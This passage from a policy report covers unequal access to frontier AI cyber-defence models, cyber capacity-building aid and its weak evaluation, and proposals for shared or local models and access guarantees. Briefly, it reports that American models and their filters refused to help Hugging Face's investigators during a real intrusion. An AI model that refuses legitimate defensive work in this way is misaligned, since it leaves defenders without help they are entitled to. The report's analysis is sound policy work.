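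Since 6 October, defenders have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes:

| Level | Who can apply | Typical use | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Investigating attacks, checking flaws | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks | Two weeks |
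| Specialized Access | Organisations | Test attacks on power grids and similar systems | None |

This is much more open than a private list of fifty partners. An individual maintainer can apply with a passport and a paid subscription. But an organisation must confirm that its staff use more than a password to log in and that it replaces its access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December, it must also use login methods that a fake website can't capture and stop using long-lived keys. In the Datefold example, the insurer could probably confirm this truthfully, but the health department could not, because it left stolen keys working for days after it learned of the attack.

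The rules are reasonable, since a stolen key to Mythos would be dangerous, but they favour institutions that already have capacity. An institution with little capacity may do better to hire a security firm, which can use the model on its behalf and give it a finished report. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for the highest level of access. A foreign company that wants to test an electricity grid with the fullest version of the model therefore needs the cooperation of both.

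### Chokepoints and satellites

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in 2019, before it applied to frontier models, in a study of global networks such as the one that carries messages between banks. Because most traffic passes through a few hubs, a state that controls a hub can cut others off, which they call the *chokepoint effect*, or watch what passes through, which they call the *panopticon effect*.

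Woodward and Rogoyski regard the June letter as the closing of a chokepoint, with a handful of AI products and the cloud services that deliver them as the hub. The letter did use that kind of power, but its motive was different. Farrell and Newman were interested in states that use hubs to coerce others, whereas the letter made no demands of foreign governments and cut off Americans as well. Still, it showed every government how quickly somebody could use the same power for coercion. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that a customer's contract or a backup plan for a supplier's bankruptcy is little help when the law forbids a solvent supplier to deliver.

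Data retention could also create a panopticon effect. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days to look for misuse, and most users in its verification programme must also accept data retention. A foreign bank that asks the model to search its code for flaws may therefore leave a record of those flaws with an American company. Nothing suggests that the US government has read such records, but a cautious defence ministry would still consider that possibility before uploading anything.

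Woodward and Rogoyski compare selective access to frontier models with access to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe built its own system despite decades of alliance with Washington because it could not fully believe any promise of continued access.

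Satellite navigation is good evidence that states will pay to escape a chokepoint, but weaker evidence that they can escape the one in frontier AI. A navigation satellite launched this year will still be useful in ten years, but a state would have to keep spending to stay at the AI frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of training a frontier model has grown 3.5-fold each year since 2020. If that continued, a state that spent $500 million to match the frontier would need $1.75 billion a year later and over $6 billion the year after. Matching an older model gets cheaper over time, so a determined state can build a model as good as last year's best. That may be enough for sorting alarms and reviewing code, but it is less likely to be enough against attackers who use this year's models.

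### How other governments responded

Most governments that wanted access first asked for it. Banks, regulators and ministries around the world lobbied Anthropic in the spring, and EU officials flew to San Francisco in late May. The Financial Times reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access, but according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*, the terms were still under negotiation. South Korea gained access through Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom, which all joined Project Glasswing in June. Their participation protects some of the AI supply chain's most important memory chips but does not necessarily help Korean hospitals. Australia's signals intelligence agency welcomed its inclusion.

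Ten days later, the letter showed these governments that they could suddenly lose the access they had won. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody else might switch off. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, reportedly told other G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes attempts at the G7 to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme. Such a scheme would help the allies at the G7 but would do nothing for Kenya or Costa Rica, and might make their exclusion more formal.

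Other organisations advertised alternatives. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted its own as free of "the risk of export controls". Lawfare sees all three as responses to American policy. Training a model takes longer than a day, so the responses must have been mostly in the timing and marketing. GLM-5.2 did prove useful in July, when Hugging Face's investigators turned to it after American models refused to help.

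Rio's choice replaced dependence on an American service with dependence on a Chinese company's past work. The city can keep the model it has, but the Chinese government could stop companies from releasing the next one, and in July the US government was reportedly considering limits on the use of Chinese open-weight models. CEPA's *Mythos danger false alarm* argues that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes only a "fragile truce" between Anthropic and the administration, so customers who stayed with Anthropic had little reason to feel secure.

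### Broken codes without names

On 5 December, who gets told about a danger became as important as who gets the tools. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that tests of unreleased models had led each company separately to mathematical flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. A software update cannot simply repair such flaws, so users have to switch to different methods.

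The companies had told the US government about the discoveries "promptly", and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and are withholding the dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't tell how long the US government knew before everyone else. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged a faster move to new encryption methods. The Record reported that the United States had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Most other governments presumably learned of it from the public announcements.

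There are good reasons for secrecy, since any hostile laboratory that learned the name of an algorithm would know where to look. But the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American networks, so governments that heard later may wonder whether anyone used the findings against them first, though no public evidence suggests that anyone did.

Governments without the details can still act, because the remedy is public. In 2024, NIST published its first *post-quantum* standards, which are encryption methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. The companies say the new findings don't affect these methods. A ministry in Zambia can adopt the same standards as the Pentagon without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. It can start by listing where it uses encryption, installing browser and server updates that support the new methods, and asking suppliers when they will update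 its other systems. Records that must stay secret for many years should come first, because a spy can copy them today and decode them later.

The ministry can't target its spending precisely. Suppose it has the money to replace either its staff identity cards or its network equipment next year. An informed government may know which of them relies on a broken method, but the ministry has to guess. It will also get less free help than it got from Project Glasswing. One team can patch wolfSSL for billions of devices, but every owner of an old payment terminal that can't run the new methods has to replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI intend to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, while a health department with no inventory may need most of that time to find out what it has.

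### Looking for the breaches

The dependence is clear even without statistics. A single letter from one department ended access to two models in every country within hours, and no foreign government had a formal say in when they came back. It is less clear whether anyone suffered a breach as a result. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among security companies, but nobody seems to have published a count of extra breaches, or even of delayed patches.

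The effect of the shutdown was probably small. Fable 5 had been available for three days, so most defenders who lost it went back to whatever they had used the week before. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's older models still worked. The outage also lasted only 19 days, less time than many victims take to discover an attack.

Project Glasswing lasted longer, but its members make a poor comparison group. They include Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, which may well have had fewer breaches than a typical clinic before they got access to a model, so a lower breach rate among partners would not show that access protected them. A fairer test would use the 1,000 open-source projects that Anthropic scanned. If Anthropic published the scan dates, researchers could pair similar projects, one scanned in March and one in June, and see whether attackers exploited flaws less often in the project scanned earlier.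 This would measure protection for everyone who uses the software, including people in countries that were never given access.

Attacks increased in the autumn, after the government lifted the controls, but Britain's cybersecurity centre found that none of the weaknesses in the incidents it described were new. If attackers got into a clinic through a known weakness in October, its lack of access to Mythos in June probably made no difference, because the patch it needed may have been available for years.

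## Programme records: training, aid and shared security services

Governments, development banks and charities have spent years training people to install patches and setting up offices to warn them of security problems. Their records list many *outputs*, such as people trained and strategies written, but far fewer *outcomes*, such as faster detection or fewer successful attacks. A programme can produce many outputs without achieving any of these outcomes.

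### From an assessment to a project

National programmes often begin when a government invites Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC), or a partner such as the World Bank or ITU, to score the country with the Oxford maturity model. The government then takes the assessors' recommendations to donors. The World Bank pays for some of this work from a trust fund that it launched in 2021 with money from Estonia, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. A strategy costs much less than the staff to carry it out, so a country can have a strategy for years before it has the staff. Albayaydh and Flechais cite case studies of Uganda in which national progress outpaced implementation on the ground.

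ITU also runs its own project, Cyber for Good, which it says has provided training, fellowships and tools to 32 of the world's least developed countries and 6 small island states. That is a wide reach, but the figures don't show how many people took part.

The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE) mainly connects donors with countries that want help. It has more than 260 members and partners, including over 60 governments, according to *U.S. Withdrawal from International Cyber Organizations Weakens Global Cooperation Against Cyber Threats*, a Just Security article by a former GFCE president. GFCE's *Global Cyber Expertise Magazine* (2025) describes regional hubs meant to give local people more say in these projects.

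Some regions share an incident response team. South-East Asian governments opened one in Singapore in 2024, and Singapore promised about $10 million over ten years to run it, or roughly $90,000 a year for each of the region's eleven states. That can pay for exchanging warnings and running joint exercises, but not for a technician in every provincial hospital.

Volunteers and companies reach institutions that governments miss. CyberPeace Builders matches skilled volunteers with NGOs that can't afford security staff. Common Good Cyber, a coalition of non-profit groups, has a fund to finance such services more steadily, and Britain and Canada were the fund's first government donors. The World Economic Forum presents CyberPeace Builders as proof that this kind of help works, but gives no figures on attacks or recovery times.

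Large firms also help their suppliers, at their own expense. Among experts whom the Forum surveyed at one of its meetings in 2025, 34% said that their organisations gave smaller partners structured help, such as training, and another 31% said that theirs helped informally. Firms that send experts to such meetings probably help their suppliers more than most do. According to the subsidy argument from the economic models, large firms have a selfish reason to help. Attacks on large firms can also harm their suppliers. A 2025 attack that halted production at the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for five weeks affected more than 5,000 suppliers.

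### Two hundred certificates

If a programme trains 200 technicians at 100 hospitals, the 200 certificates it issues are an output. A drop in the time those hospitals take to act on an urgent warning, from ten days to four, is an outcome, provided that untrained hospitals didn't speed up just as much.

Few programmes collect the second kind of evidence. For example, BAE Systems' *International Cyber Capacity Building in the Indo-Pacific* (2026) is the contractor's own account of three years of training, workshops and tailored strategies that it led with British government funding. In Malawi, researchers found that government bodies used general tools such as audits, and that none had a method designed for evaluating security training.

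At a conference in Accra in November 2023, donors and agencies promised to "accelerate efforts" to measure results, according to GCSCC's *Cyber Capacity Building Impact Evaluation* (2024). At a workshop described in GCSCC's *Driving impact*, participants complained that evaluation had little funding and that nobody had combined long-term data across programmes. GCSCC has also linked national income to maturity scores, according to NRD Cyber Security's *Evaluating cyber capacity building*, but this link can't show what a particular course achieved.

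Randomised trials would give clearer answers. Sheriff (2025), in *A Tale of Two Conferences*, notes that security programmes very rarely attempt them, and that outside events may hide a programme's effect. Trials would also need to be large. Suppose a hospital has a 5% chance of a serious breach each year and training halves it. About five of 100 untrained hospitals would have a breach in a year, compared with two or three of 100 trained ones, a difference that luck alone could easily produce. By the usual statistical standards, a one-year trial would need about 900 hospitals in each group.

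A trial of response times could be much smaller. If 30% of untrained hospitals act on a test warning within a day, and training raises this to 60%, about 40 hospitals in each group would be enough. A programme that can't train every hospital in its first year could draw lots for the early places and compare those hospitals with the ones still waiting. According to Digital Watch's *Main Session*, Brendan Dowling, then Australia's cyber ambassador, suggested at an international meeting that programmes should judge progress through exercises and simulations.

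Britain evaluates some of its domestic programmes more thoroughly. The *Evaluation of the Cyber AI Hub* from DSIT, the British government's technology department, is part of a study of a Northern Ireland programme's implementation, impact and value for money. The evaluators began in 2024, while the programme was still running, so they can collect evidence that would be hard to reconstruct later. DSIT's *Evaluation of the UKC3 programme 2024-2025* examines support for regional groups of security companies. That programme aimed to create new businesses and increase the supply of recruits, so even a good result would not show that local organisations such as hospitals were safer.

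### Ten hours instead of forty-two

One shared service has a measured outcome. Britain's NCSC pays a company to find websites that imitate British government bodies and have them taken down. In 2017 the service removed 18,067 of these sites. The median site stayed up for 10 hours, compared with 42 hours before the service began. The NCSC compared its own figures before and after, with no control group, and criminals might have changed their methods over the same period. But the measure is closely tied to harm, because a fake tax page can't steal a password once it is offline. The service also protects people who deal with a council, even if the council has no security staff and doesn't know the service exists.

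The US aid agency, USAID, gave IBM a $95 million contract for training and better protection of critical infrastructure in Albania, Moldova, Azerbaijan, Kosovo and other countries. USAID could also have IBM send a response team within 72 hours of an attack, according to Washington Technology's *IBM contract for overseas cyber assistance canned amid USAID shutdown* (2025). When the US government cancelled the contract in early 2025, trained staff kept their knowledge, but the response team was no longer on call.

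The NCSC pays for its service from a national budget, and the country that benefits decides whether to continue it. Albania had no such control over IBM's contract. The NCSC's service also produces a figure that a finance ministry can check every year. A response team may go a year without a call and look like a waste of money, even if it is needed soon afterwards.

Good results don't seem to explain which American programmes survived, either. Costa Rica kept the $25 million the United States had committed after the 2022 attacks. The Cipher Brief's *USAID Cuts Demolish Cyber Assistance to U.S. Allies and Partners* (2025) attributes this to Costa Rica's leaders, a waiver from Secretary of State Marco Rubio, and the money coming from a newer State Department fund instead of USAID. A CyberScoop opinion piece praised the same fund for getting experts to partner countries quickly after an attack.

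The Cipher Brief also reports that American help let a Costa Rican oil refinery "repel" ransomware in late 2024. "Recover from" would be more accurate, because the state oil company had to sell fuel by hand while its payment systems were down. The help may well have shortened the disruption. Measuring by how much would require a comparison with similar attacks where no help came, and this account, from two advocates of cyber aid, covers only one success.

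### What Washington stopped paying for

The United States had long been one of the largest donors, but in 2025 it began to withdraw. It cut USAID cyber programmes worth more than $175 million, over half of that in the IBM contract. It also stopped funding civilian cyber support for Ukraine under the Tallinn Mechanism, an arrangement with allies for which it had guaranteed half the money. The head of a coalition of companies assisting Ukraine called the mechanism difficult for Ukrainians to access, according to The Cipher Brief's *How Trump's Foreign Aid Freeze Could Set Back U.S. Cybersecurity*.

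GAO's *Cyber Diplomacy* describes how the US State Department created a single cyber bureau in 2022 to bring scattered work together. Ma (2025), in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, reports that a reorganisation then spread the bureau's experts across the department and reduced the money for partner countries. Ma tracks the recommendations of a US commission on cyber policy and found that the share of the original ones fully in force fell from 48% to 35% in a year.

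In January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the GFCE and 65 other organisations. The administration called such bodies redundant and wasteful, but gave no specific reason for leaving the GFCE. ITIF's *America's Cyber Withdrawal Needs a Replacement* (2026) accepts that a government may reasonably review its memberships, but argues that something must replace those it gives up.

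Support at home shrank too:

| Federal support | What happened |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks | The White House proposed cutting its 2026 budget by nearly 17% and its staff by about a third, then proposed a further $700 million cut for 2027 |
| Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which gives states and localities warnings and security services | Federal funding ended in September 2025, and the centre began charging for membership |
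| State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program | The original four years of funding ran out in 2025, and state officials were still asking Congress to renew the programme in November 2026 |

*This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026) reports that the 2027 proposal could mean 900 more layoffs at CISA. Congress doesn't have to follow such proposals. For 2026, a House committee approved a cut of only 5%.

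The US State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program matters most to small communities, because states must spend at least 80% of the money on local governments. SC Media's *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants* (2026) describes a request for that amount each year and bills that would extend the programme to 2033. The United States has about 90,000 local governments, so 80% of $300 million would give each only about $2,700, too little for a town to hire anyone. Many states therefore adopted a "whole-of-state" approach, in which local governments can share services that the state buys or runs. Quinlan's *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities* (2026) reports that state technology chiefs made renewal their top request to Congress for the coming year. StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026) reports that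 officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee cited faster, AI-powered attacks when arguing for the money.

A membership fee for MS-ISAC is likely to drive away the members with the least money. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to restore the program's federal funding and wrote to every governor asking for support (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Warner unveils bill to restore cyber information-sharing program funding*). Governments can also now pay the fee out of federal grants, but this helps only those with grant money left to spend (Center for Internet Security, *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*).

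### Who stepped in

AI companies have filled a small part of the gap inside the United States. StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026) reports that the Center for Internet Security, the non-profit that runs MS-ISAC, began a pilot with OpenAI in September to give state and local governments AI defences. Anthropic has offered these governments up to $15 million (see the previous section), which is 5% of the $300 million they want every year. The companies are also offering tools, but counties still need staff to use them. StateScoop's *States confront growing cyber gaps as critical infrastructure threats rise, report finds* (2026) lists unreliable funding and smaller jurisdictions' limited resources among state technology chiefs' main worries.

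European countries, other English-speaking allies and regional organisations continue to run programmes, but Just Security doubts that they can replace the United States. Britain is an unlikely substitute because it decided in 2025 to cut its aid budget from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027. Okolo reports that the United Arab Emirates has announced $1 billion for AI infrastructure and services in Africa, rather than for security staff.

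American supporters of cyber aid say that the cuts endanger the United States too. Just Security argues that attackers route their operations through countries with weak institutions to hide. Unlike with the weak links in the economic models, the victim need not do business with the weak country. A working response team there could help investigators shut down a server or preserve evidence. But attackers can also rent or hijack machines in rich countries, so closing one route may only move them to another. The argument is a stronger case for funding response teams that cooperate across borders than for training every hospital.

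### Plans for AI

The UN General Assembly adopted two non-binding resolutions in 2024, one led by the United States and one by China, that urge richer countries to help poorer ones build AI capacity. In February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund for skills, data and affordable computing. If 130 developing countries shared it equally, each would get about $23 million for security and much else, slightly less than the United States committed to Costa Rica's security alone.

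Earlier pledges are a reason for caution. In 2023 Britain, Canada, the United States and others promised £80 million for AI development in sub-Saharan Africa, including laboratories, fellowships and help with laws. Okolo found few public updates after that, so outsiders have little way to tell whether the programme has done useful work.

National AI security and safety institutes cooperate more narrowly, by testing AI models together and comparing methods. Kenya is the only African founding member of the network they formed in 2024. A recent exercise covered *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Such work could help a Kenyan institute check whether a model's safeguards work in Swahili before a ministry buys the model. The network doesn't provide staff to install patches at that ministry, and most countries have no institute that could join.

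*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* is a November 2025 proposal from the Chinese-led World Internet Conference. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) complain that most help for developing countries comes in short phases, with little support afterwards. They want long-term help with training, regulation, standards and risk management, and cite the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Trade Organization (WTO) as models.

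Both organisations help poorer members meet obligations that all members share. WTO staff train officials to apply trade rules, and the WHO helps countries build the ability its regulations require to detect and report outbreaks. AI security has no comparable worldwide rules, so a new body would first have to settle what it was helping countries to achieve. A permanent organisation can also lose funding. The United States, long the WHO's largest funder, left it in January 2026.

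The proposal also includes debt relief for countries that reach capacity targets, which could give finance ministers a strong reason to care about security. If assessors counted laws and offices, as national indices do, governments could earn relief for these even if security did not improve. Targets based on test warnings or recovery drills would be harder to meet without real capacity.

### Whose priorities?

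Critics say that cyber aid follows the donor's interests, and its American defenders largely agree. The Cipher Brief praises USAID for helping countries buy American telecoms equipment instead of Chinese. Just Security explains that the United States funded GFCE work in the Balkans partly to counter Russia, and in the Pacific and South-East Asia to limit Chinese interference. Such motives can sustain funding when generosity would not, and a Moldovan power company benefits from better security whatever the donor's reasons. But they also direct money to contested regions, so a poor country that no great power is competing over may get less even if its needs are greater.

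Donors also duplicate each other's work. Speakers at the meeting that Digital Watch covered said recipient countries often feel overwhelmed by uncoordinated projects. A response team of six people can lose much of its year to hosting assessors and attending overlapping courses. The GFCE runs a public database of projects, the Cybil Portal, so that donors can check what others are already doing. The United States had complained of redundancy, but when it left the GFCE it gave up a seat in one of the few bodies set up to reduce it.

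Trained staff often leave for better pay, but how much this matters depends on whom the programme is meant to protect. Suppose a programme trains 100 civil servants, and three years later 40 still work for the government, 35 work for local banks and 25 have gone abroad. The government has lost 60% of them, while the country has lost 25%. A donor that wants to protect ministries could pay part of the salaries of those who stay, while one that wants to protect the whole economy might accept the moves to banks.

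Some training can help governments spy on their citizens. A technician who can search a ministry's network traffic for an intruder can also search it for a journalist's source. In 2020 the campaign group Privacy International published documents showing that EU bodies had trained foreign police forces in methods such as monitoring social media and extracting data from phones. In 2022 the EU's ombudsman found that the European Commission had not shown that it properly assessed the human rights risks of such projects in Africa. Donors can assess these risks before they fund a project, and can favour work that is of little use for spying, such as backups and patching. The risk is harder to reduce for a national response team, because it has to see some network traffic to look for intruders.

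## Policy proposals: sharing models, computing power and fixes

Training programmes help an institution use its existing tools better. Other proposals would give it better tools or reduce the number of flaws it must handle. All of them compete for money with patching, stronger logins, backups and monitoring, which need no AI and would have prevented many serious attacks. In 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the eastern United States for days after criminals logged in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password.

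### Who gets a model first

Differential access can be loose or strict. A 2025 proposal for AI developers describes three approaches, which depend on how dangerous the model is:

| Approach | Type of model | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Adds little to what attackers can already do | Everyone, with extra help for chosen defenders |
| Manage access | Could do serious damage in the wrong hands | Trusted defenders get most of its abilities, and others get a version with safeguards |
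| Deny by default | Could give a small criminal group the abilities of a state | A few defenders, or only the developer and governments |

Project Glasswing began close to the third approach. Anthropic's later system, with three levels of access, is closer to the second.

The proposal ranks defenders by maturity and by criticality, meaning how much others depend on them. The maker of a popular operating system scores high on both. A water company scores high on criticality but often low on maturity, while an independent security researcher may be the opposite. The proposal ranks the water company above the researcher, but it also advises developers to give advanced models only to organisations that meet basic standards, such as monitoring their own systems and having a record of resolving incidents. A water company that has never detected an intrusion has no such record, so the standards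 exclude many highly ranked institutions.

Foreign ties can also exclude applicants. Brookings' *Is open access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries* warned that African governments might fail the licence conditions in the American export rule of January 2025, partly because China supplies much of the continent's AI technology. That rule no longer applies, but the 2025 proposal also suggests checking applicants' exposure to hostile countries, and a future licence scheme could do the same.

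Vetting makes sense because each additional organisation with access increases the risk that an attacker will steal login details. Suppose each approved organisation has a 1% chance each year of losing its login details this way. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 40%. With 1,000, it is almost certain. A programme large enough to include every clinic would probably also give some attackers access through stolen logins.

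An institution with weak security can benefit from a model without having its own account. In one version of the 2025 proposal, a government or developer keeps the model and uses it to run test attacks for others. A hospital, for example, would give permission and get a report of what the model found. Britain's service for removing fake websites already protects councils in a similar way. But the hospital would still have to fix the problems. If it is two years behind on its patches, a free scanner will already find more problems than its technician can fix, and the money for the test would be better spent on a second technician.

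### Help for defenders, help for attackers

Any plan to widen access could also help attackers, because a developer can't easily release a model's skill at patching flaws without its skill at exploiting them. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* explains that the same improvements in coding and reasoning made Mythos Preview better at both.

Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation and others argued for open-weight models in a joint statement in July 2026. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the signatories said that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders can't inspect. In the same week, OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington. Both sides had a commercial interest, since many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or products built on open models, and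 OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed ones.

The history of *fuzzers*, programs that bombard software with strange inputs to make it crash, lends some support to the case for openness. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people feared that they would help attackers find flaws. Anthropic accepts that they did, but says that fuzzers are now a critical part of defence.

The comparison with fuzzers is less reassuring for a clinic that takes four months to install a patch. Fuzzers protect the clinic when software makers use them and send out fixes. If everyone gets a better flaw-finding model on the same day, attackers may need only days to exploit the flaws they find, while the clinic will still need four months to install a patch. The clinic is safer if the makers of its software get the model first.

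Other uses of AI carry less risk. A model that explains a suspicious login or checks that last night's backup isn't blank can help the clinic immediately, and attackers gain little from it. Developers could therefore set access by task as well as by user. They could offer log analysis and configuration checks to everyone, let software makers search for flaws before others can, and allow only vetted testers to write working attacks.

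Filters would enforce these lines imperfectly. A maintainer may need to run an attack to confirm that a patch stops it, and filters blocked Hugging Face's investigators during a real intrusion. The arrangement would also last only until open-weight models caught up.

### Promises between governments

A state with access to a model can still lose it overnight, as every foreign user of Fable 5 did in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to negotiate guarantees like those countries use for energy and defence supplies. Under these guarantees, a producer state would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult its partners first, and provide exceptions and remedies. Even if it cut off the general public, it would maintain access for allied security agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and incident responders.

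An exception for responders would work only if AI companies already had a verified list of the responders' accounts. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality on 12 June, so without such a list, a treaty that protected Kenya's response team would have been useless. Keeping a list takes little effort, and governments could test it once a year by pretending to restrict a model and checking who can still log in.

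A guarantee costs little money, but a state may have to make concessions to get one. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in return for its AI partnership with the United States. A poor country that relies on Chinese telephone networks might be worse off accepting such terms than losing the model.

Small states would have more to bargain with if they negotiated together. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) proposes small groups of countries whose strengths complement each other. The light-based components in advanced AI chips, for example, depend on specialist firms in France, Israel, Sweden and the United States. But a country that uses this leverage can lose it. Liu describes how Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, and South Korea responded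 by developing its own suppliers. A country that only buys finished AI has no such component to withhold and would have to offer something else, such as votes, minerals or a large regional market.

The main doubt about any guarantee is whether a government would keep it in an emergency. In June, American officials believed that people could bypass a model's safeguards, and a month's notice would have given attackers a month to do so. A realistic guarantee would therefore let governments restrict public access immediately but require a separate, explained decision to cut off registered responders. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that June may prove to be an exception, but they expect governments to reuse a power that has been shown to work. The talks need a few officials rather than a new budget, so they take almost no resources from patching.

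### A model on local machines

Nobody abroad can switch off an open-weight model that runs on a state's own computers. Woodward and Rogoyski give rough costs for this and related measures:

| What the state gets | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Computers under its control that run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
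| A model adapted to a national language or a particular field | Less than $10 million per model |
| Staff to test, adapt and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Control over its data and the right to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly legal work |

A small state can't afford all of this. The staff alone would use up $50 million in five years, even at $10 million a year.

A single machine for a national security team is much cheaper. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 *accelerators*, the specialised chips that run AI models, for Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a cluster of 100,000 accelerators at $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 each. At that rate, 64 would cost between $1.9 million and $3.2 million, though a small buyer would probably pay more. Electricity for the 64 accelerators, which would draw roughly 100 kilowatts, would cost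 about $130,000 a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. If storage and installation cost $1 million and six engineers earn $60,000 a year each, the total over five years is about $6.5 million.

The same money would pay 52 technicians $25,000 a year for five years. In a country where hospitals are months behind on patches, the technicians would almost certainly prevent more breaches. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an IBM study in which organisations that used AI and automation extensively for security saved an average of over $2 million per breach. But those organisations probably also had more money and staff, so AI may explain only part of the saving.

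A local model is most useful for work with secret files or work that can't wait for permission from abroad. It can sort security alerts, review code and explain malicious programs, none of which needs the newest model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months in the length of task they can complete. It finds that either kind is adequate for tasks that take a person less than eight hours. In AISI's tests, open models lag by a similar amount in hacking, so a team with only a local model would sometimes face attackers with a better one.

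Having a model's weights is also not enough. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that models, unlike ordinary software, need computing power, further training, deployment and oversight before people can benefit from them, and that only a few organisations can currently provide these. It proposes that public institutions provide them. A health ministry, for example, might rather send its questions to a national server run by specialists than install a model itself.

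The state would still depend on foreign suppliers for chips. In an index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, about 70% of national AI projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. But a state can keep using the chips it has for years after a supplier stops selling them, whereas it loses access to an online model the same day the supplier withdraws it.

The supply of new open-weight models could also end. Mozilla reports that Washington debated in the summer whether to ban open models and decided against it. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise states to keep their own copies of the weights and rehearse switching to them. Saving a copy costs almost nothing, so a state that can't afford the accelerators could save the weights now and arrange to rent machines at home or in a neighbouring country if it ever needs them. It should test that arrangement before an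 emergency. In June 2026, the US government gave its own national security agencies similar advice, telling them to use several suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

### One machine for five countries

Five countries that shared the $6.5 million machine would pay $1.3 million each. They could also share the engineers, who may be harder to find than the money. Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* covers a workshop on a worldwide version of this idea, modelled partly on Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. The panellists stressed that computing power must come with investment in local skills. Vaccination also needs trained staff, but its protection lasts after they leave, whereas an AI server is useful only while someone is there to operate it.

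Latin American institutions pooled resources to build Latam-GPT, an open language model for the region. More than 60 institutions and 200 specialists worked on it, according to Access Partnership's *Launch of the first open large language model for Latin America*. Tech Policy Press' *LatamGPT navigates the gap between regional aspiration and market realities* reports that universities in the region now have computing resources and ways of working together that did not exist three years earlier.

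Each country can then adapt the shared model cheaply. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* describes low-rank adaptation, which adds small trainable parts to a model and leaves the rest unchanged. Brazil could add a part for its Pix payment system and Chile could add one for its public health insurer, in days rather than months. However, the adapted versions inherit the original's assumptions, such as how it splits words into tokens, and would also inherit any security flaw.

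Tech Policy Press' *What does AI sovereignty mean for Latin America* doubts that people will choose Latam-GPT over the leading models, and asks who in the region has the computing power and engineers to build on the project's data. The project also relies on commercial cloud services. It is evidence that institutions in many countries can cooperate on AI, but it wasn't built for security and provides no information about breaches.

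Shared testing may be a better place to start than a shared model. If one team checks whether a model's safeguards work in Swahili, every Swahili-speaking country can use the result. Access Partnership suggests that the Latam-GPT coalition could develop common tests in Spanish and Portuguese. A testing team would need to rent machines only to run the tests.

Sharing a server is harder because its members may all need it at once. Suppose it can support two investigations at a time. That is enough when attacks arrive separately, but if a flaw in widely used software hits all five countries in the same week, three of them will have to wait. The countries need to agree beforehand on who goes first, perhaps putting hospitals ahead of tax offices regardless of country. Otherwise, the host country will be tempted to put its own investigations first.

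### Repair at the source

When a maintainer fixes a flaw in shared software, no clinic has to defend against it. This is best-shot work, which one good team can do for everybody. AI has already made flaws easier to find, but most of those that Mythos Preview found in open-source projects were still waiting for repair in May. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports 23,019 possible flaws, including less serious ones. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726. Anthropic says it has also confirmed many flaws that it doesn't yet have the capacity to report.

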